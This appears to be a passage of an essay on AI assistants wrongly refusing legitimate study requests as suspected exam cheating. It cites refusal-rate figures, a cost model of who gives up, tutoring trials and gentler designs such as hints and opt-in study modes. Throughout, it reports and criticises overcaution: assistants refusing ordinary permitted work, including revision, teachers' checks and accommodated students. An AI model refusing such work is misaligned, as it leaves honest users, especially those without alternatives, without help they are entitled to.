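False refusals matter mainly because some users who break no rule can't easily ask elsewhere, and others believe the refusal and stop. Those who ask again or open another app lose only a minute or two.

### Why honest requests look like cheating

Most false refusals of this kind probably happen because the assistant mistakes practice for an exam. A student revising from an old paper pastes in question 4 and asks for the answer, as a cheat would. Someone checking finished work pastes in the question with their own attempt and asks if it is right, which a candidate in a live exam would also want to know. OpenAI identified as many as 70 million conversations a week in which people tested themselves. Of these, 51% included a request for practice and 36% a check for misconceptions. If ChatGPT refused to help in one in a thousand of these conversations,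 that would be up to 70,000 refusals a week.

Teachers also send exam questions to chatbots. A teacher who wants to know whether a chatbot can solve next week's exam has to paste in questions that no student has seen. Serrano's graders at Brown relied on ChatGPT's answers to the midterm questions when they looked for signs of cheating. An assistant that refused anything resembling an exam question would have been no use to them.

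The assistant can also be right that an exam or contest is under way but wrong about what its rules allow. Ploum's students could choose to use chatbots in their exam, and Codeforces lets contestants translate problems with AI during a contest. Truthfully telling the assistant that the exam or contest is live would only make a refusal more likely.

Sometimes the rules make an exception for one person. OpenAI profiles Ava Morton, a teacher in Georgia who uses ChatGPT to simplify texts and rephrase questions for pupils with dyslexia, ADHD or autism. Suppose a university lets a dyslexic student use a chatbot this way in an exam that bans AI for everyone else. The request would look like cheating, and a photo of the exam paper might include the ban. To get help, the student would have to tell the chatbot about a disability, and it might still refuse.

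Research by Pattison and others, cited in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, describes "blind refusal", in which models decline to help someone get round a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. A student who explains that the ban doesn't apply to them could easily sound like someone trying to get round it, so a model might refuse them too.

### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports how often recent Claude models refused requests that touched on sensitive subjects but were fine to answer. The tests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages.

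| Model | Refused with no system prompt | Refused on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

All four models refused more on claude.ai, the site ordinary users visit, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The tests also left out the extra filters Anthropic runs in its products, so users may see more refusals than the table shows.

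Results are much worse in other tests. In *RefusalBench*, three models refused more than half of the biology prompts that the researchers had written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused these slightly more often than the borderline ones (57.9% versus 51.9%).

Biology is a special case because companies accept many false refusals there to avoid helping with a weapon, and they have much less reason to be so strict about homework. But Anthropic's low rates may not carry over to exam questions either. A harmless question on a sensitive subject usually differs in some way from a harmful one, whereas a student revising and a student cheating can send identical text. The nearest figure comes from Meguimtsop and Acuna, who saw 2% of benign research requests refused, and more under stricter instructions. The 4% in the earlier example is a plausible guess.

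Refusals can also burden a few people heavily even when the average burden is low. If the words "final examination" at the top of a page trigger the refusal, a student who photographs 40 pages of old exam papers may be refused 40 times, while someone asking about recipes is unaffected.

### The selection argument

An assistant may give the same refusal to a student revising with a past paper and to one cheating during an exam. The student who is revising may assume that the assistant knows the rules and close the chat, or write a paragraph explaining that the paper is from 2023. The cheating student, who half expected a refusal, opens another app. The refusal may deprive the honest student of an evening's help, but it delays the cheat by only a minute. According to this selection argument, refusals work best on people who tend to obey, and most of those people weren't cheating.

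The argument can be put into the earlier model. Let r be the share of wrongly refused users who give up, L what each of them loses, and k the cost of going elsewhere. The average cost of a false refusal is then:

h = r·L + (1 − r)·k

If an honest user loses 30 minutes by giving up and one minute by switching, h is 3.9 minutes when 10% give up and 18.4 minutes when 60% do. This nearly fivefold increase would raise the 6% break-even rate in the earlier example to about 28%. Adding friction to make cheats more likely to give up will usually make honest users more likely to give up too, which raises h.

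There is a little evidence that honest users take refusals more calmly. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had imagined a bad reason for their question reacted more negatively to a refusal than those who had imagined a good one. This is surprising, since the second group had been wronged. But the participants were playing a part and could not look for help elsewhere, so we can learn little from the result about who would give up.

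Students with nothing to hide also switch tools when one annoys them. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), programming students used an AI teaching assistant that either answered directly or replied with guiding questions. Of the 132 students, 20 also used another chatbot during the experiment. The highest rate was seven out of 30, in one of the groups that got guiding questions, but that could be chance. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that 13 cybersecurity students abandoned their course's AI tutor for other resources, commonly other chatbots or the course's Discord chat. One switched to ChatGPT because they felt the tutor didn't think hard enough about the problem.

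The selection argument is probably right about cheats but probably overstates the harm to many honest users, because a student revising at home with two chatbots on their phone can get round a false refusal as easily as a cheat can.

### Who can't easily go elsewhere

The argument is strongest where the rules allow only one tool. Some courses permit the university's own assistant and nothing else. If it wrongly refuses a question, a compliant student has no permitted alternative, whereas a cheat will ignore the rule and open a rival app. In the formula, r is therefore high for the students the university should least want to burden. Pupils on school accounts can be in the same position if the school blocks other chatbots.

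How much a refusal hinders someone also depends on their skill. An experienced user knows that leaving out the word "exam" often helps, while a beginner may think the refusal is final. People writing in a second language can find it harder to explain why a request is legitimate, and their explanation may sound like an excuse. Anthropic tested in seven languages but pooled the results, so its table doesn't show whether false refusals are more common in some languages.

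People also lose more from a refusal when they have nobody else to ask. Doreen Mayrell teaches college algebra to high-school students in Texas, some of whom leave class to work a shift or look after younger siblings. She builds custom chatbots around her notes so that they can get help when they have time. OpenAI, which profiles her, also cites an international test in which 47% of disadvantaged students scored below basic proficiency in mathematics, compared with 14% of advantaged ones. OpenAI has a commercial interest in promoting chatbots, but a refusal at ten in the evening may still leave a student stuck on a problem that a classmate could take to a private tutor.

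### Flat refusals and redirection

In a study by Nahar and colleagues, participants gave unexplained refusals an average satisfaction score of about 1.2, while replies from a system that never refused averaged 3.4. However, their overall opinion of the system was much the same whether it refused never, occasionally or often. An honest user who meets a refusal may therefore be annoyed about that one answer without thinking much worse of the assistant. But participants were told only that the system couldn't answer, and being wrongly suspected of cheating probably upsets people more.

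Zheng and colleagues found that people minded redirection less than a flat refusal but slightly more than a refusal with an explanation. In their experiment, redirecting meant offering general resources on a safer topic, which wouldn't help a student stuck on a particular equation. A tutor that gives hints at least keeps working on the student's problem.

Even so, hints can be irritating. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compared a tutor that helped on request, one that withheld help and one that adjusted its help to what the learner did. Learners found the tutor that helped on request the least frustrating and the one that withheld help the most. But when asked to name the most frustrating tutor, 40 chose the one that adjusted its help, as many as chose the one that withheld it, and 18 chose the one that helped on request.

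Much of the burden seems to come from tutors that lack context about the student's work. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, students whose assistant asked guiding questions without context sent an average of 11.1 messages per problem. When the same style of tutoring had full context, they sent 5.1, close to the 4.1 and 4.7 sent to assistants that answered directly. A general chatbot that redirects a pasted question usually lacks that context, such as the lecture notes or the student's earlier attempts.

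Students can like a tutor that won't give them the answer. In a survey reported in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), students agreed that their Python tutor avoided complete solutions, and still slightly preferred it to general chatbots for learning. They particularly valued how well it matched the course. But students who say a tool is good for learning may still use a different one when a deadline is close.

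### A trial in Turkey

Withholding answers can also benefit the person who wanted them. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). The trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about 50 mathematics classes over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

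One group of students practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, a second with a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to protect learning, and a third without AI. OpenAI describes the second chatbot as a tutor configured with hints that teachers had designed. All three groups later worked without AI.

| | Grades in practice, compared with no AI | Later grades without AI |
|---|---|---|
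| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | Loss largely avoided |

If the students who never had AI averaged 50 marks in the later test, a 17% loss would mean an average of about 41.5 for those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot. Bastani and colleagues attribute the loss to students using the chatbot as a crutch during practice. None of them was cheating, because the researchers had given them the tool. The harm came from getting answers too easily, so an assistant that held back answers could have helped these students without preventing any cheating.

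If an honest student doing homework learns more from a hint than from the answer they asked for, h is negative, and redirection does net good even if every cheater goes elsewhere.

The result may not apply widely. The tutor prevented most of a loss, but it didn't teach students more than they would have learned by themselves. A flat refusal might have protected them equally well if they had then done the exercises alone, as the group without AI did. It's also impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from withholding answers and how much from good hints. Teachers had prepared those hints for the course, perhaps including some for problems that GPT-4 got wrong, and a general chatbot doesn't have them.

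Most importantly, these students practised in class with the tool they had been given. Outside class, students can switch to another one, as a physicist who teaches a computing course of about 15 students describes in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026). The course had a chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers. It was excellent for students who were willing to engage with it, but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". The students who switched to that model were presumably those who most needed protecting from easy answers.

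Two other trials of guided tutoring had encouraging results, but neither isolates the effect of withholding answers, because neither had a group that could ask an AI for the answer. OpenAI cites a Harvard experiment in which students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI physics tutor as in an active-learning class. In the UK, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compared human tutors with LearnLM, a Google model that taught by asking questions while a human tutor supervised. Students who had used LearnLM got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had only a human tutor, but the difference could be due to chance.

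### When someone reasonably wants the answer

A student who has done nine steps of a proof and wants to see the tenth may know what help they need. So may someone revising who has tried the question and wants a model solution, or a parent checking a child's fractions. Many adults want an answer rather than a lesson, such as a formula to finish a spreadsheet, and a chatbot that asks them what the first step might be wastes their time. Guided help can also stop being useful as people improve. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, 11 students said they had outgrown the tutor.

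One reply is that adults also misjudge what they need. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help were not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. In another experiment, by Barcaui, people who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who studied traditionally.

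The risk of learning less is a good reason to warn adults, but a poor reason to refuse them. The engineers who used AI to understand the code tended to retain what they learned, while those who had it do the work tended not to. They chose how to use it, so those who learned more may just have been more motivated, but some people clearly still learn with an assistant that gives answers. An adult can also decide that finishing a job today matters more than learning a skill they may never use again. When a teacher sets homework for a 14-year-old, the teacher has already decided that the student should learn the skill.

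Treating teenagers and adults differently requires telling them apart, and mistakes inconvenience users. For example, an adult whom OpenAI's software mistakes for a teenager also gets the homework reminders until they prove their age.

### Lighter designs

A company or school that wants to discourage cheating has several options besides a flat refusal. They differ in what they ask of an honest user and of a cheat:

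| Design | What an honest user has to do | What a cheat has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Explain, or find another tool | Reword, or find another tool |
| Asking for context | Answer truthfully | Lie |
| Redirection | Work through hints, or insist | Insist, or find another tool |
| Opt-in study mode | Nothing, unless they choose it | Nothing |
| Signal from the organiser | Nothing, if the signal fits their case | Remove the signal, or find another tool |

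If an assistant asks for context, such as whether a question comes from a live exam, an honest user can answer in one short message. Some cheats may be reluctant to lie, but people often don't answer a chatbot's questions properly. The adaptive tutor in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* got replies such as "it's fine", complaints about the interface and requests that it do the work. An assistant that refused everyone who replied like that would turn away many honest but impatient users. If it helped them all, asking would do little except remind people of the rules.

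*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a mathematics chatbot that responds to a pasted homework question with guiding questions, but gives the answer if the student specifically asks for it. This seems a sensible compromise for homework, because students who want the answer need to send only one more message, and those who pasted the question out of habit get a chance to think. It would stop few people who had already decided to cheat, since they could get the answer the same way.

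Opt-in modes burden almost nobody, but people may not use them. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), a chatbot that included guided hints in its replies improved learning by 45% over the baseline without making the work feel harder. The median participant never pressed the separate "hint" and "solution" buttons. Scheduling may work better than a button. OpenAI lets both teenagers and parents set Study Hours, so a teenager can decide on Saturday that Sunday evening's chats will start in Study Mode. The schedule restricts only teenagers who chose it or whose parents did.

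Signals from the organiser, such as Chegg's Honor Shield or a printed ban on AI inside each question, are the most promising option for exams, because the organiser can supply the rules the assistant lacks. Course assistants can give instructors more control. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) presents PeteChat, a university assistant that withholds direct solutions, and draws on earlier tools such as CodeHelp, whose settings instructors can change. An instructor could set such an assistant to give full answers in revision week and no help during the exam. If the software allowed settings for individual students, the instructor could also enter an approved accommodation once, so the student wouldn't have to explain a disability in the middle of a test.

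This moves some of the burden to instructors, who have to keep the settings up to date. CodeHelp also lets instructors see students' requests for help, and a student who is embarrassed about not understanding fractions may prefer to ask a chatbot in a conversation the teacher can't read.
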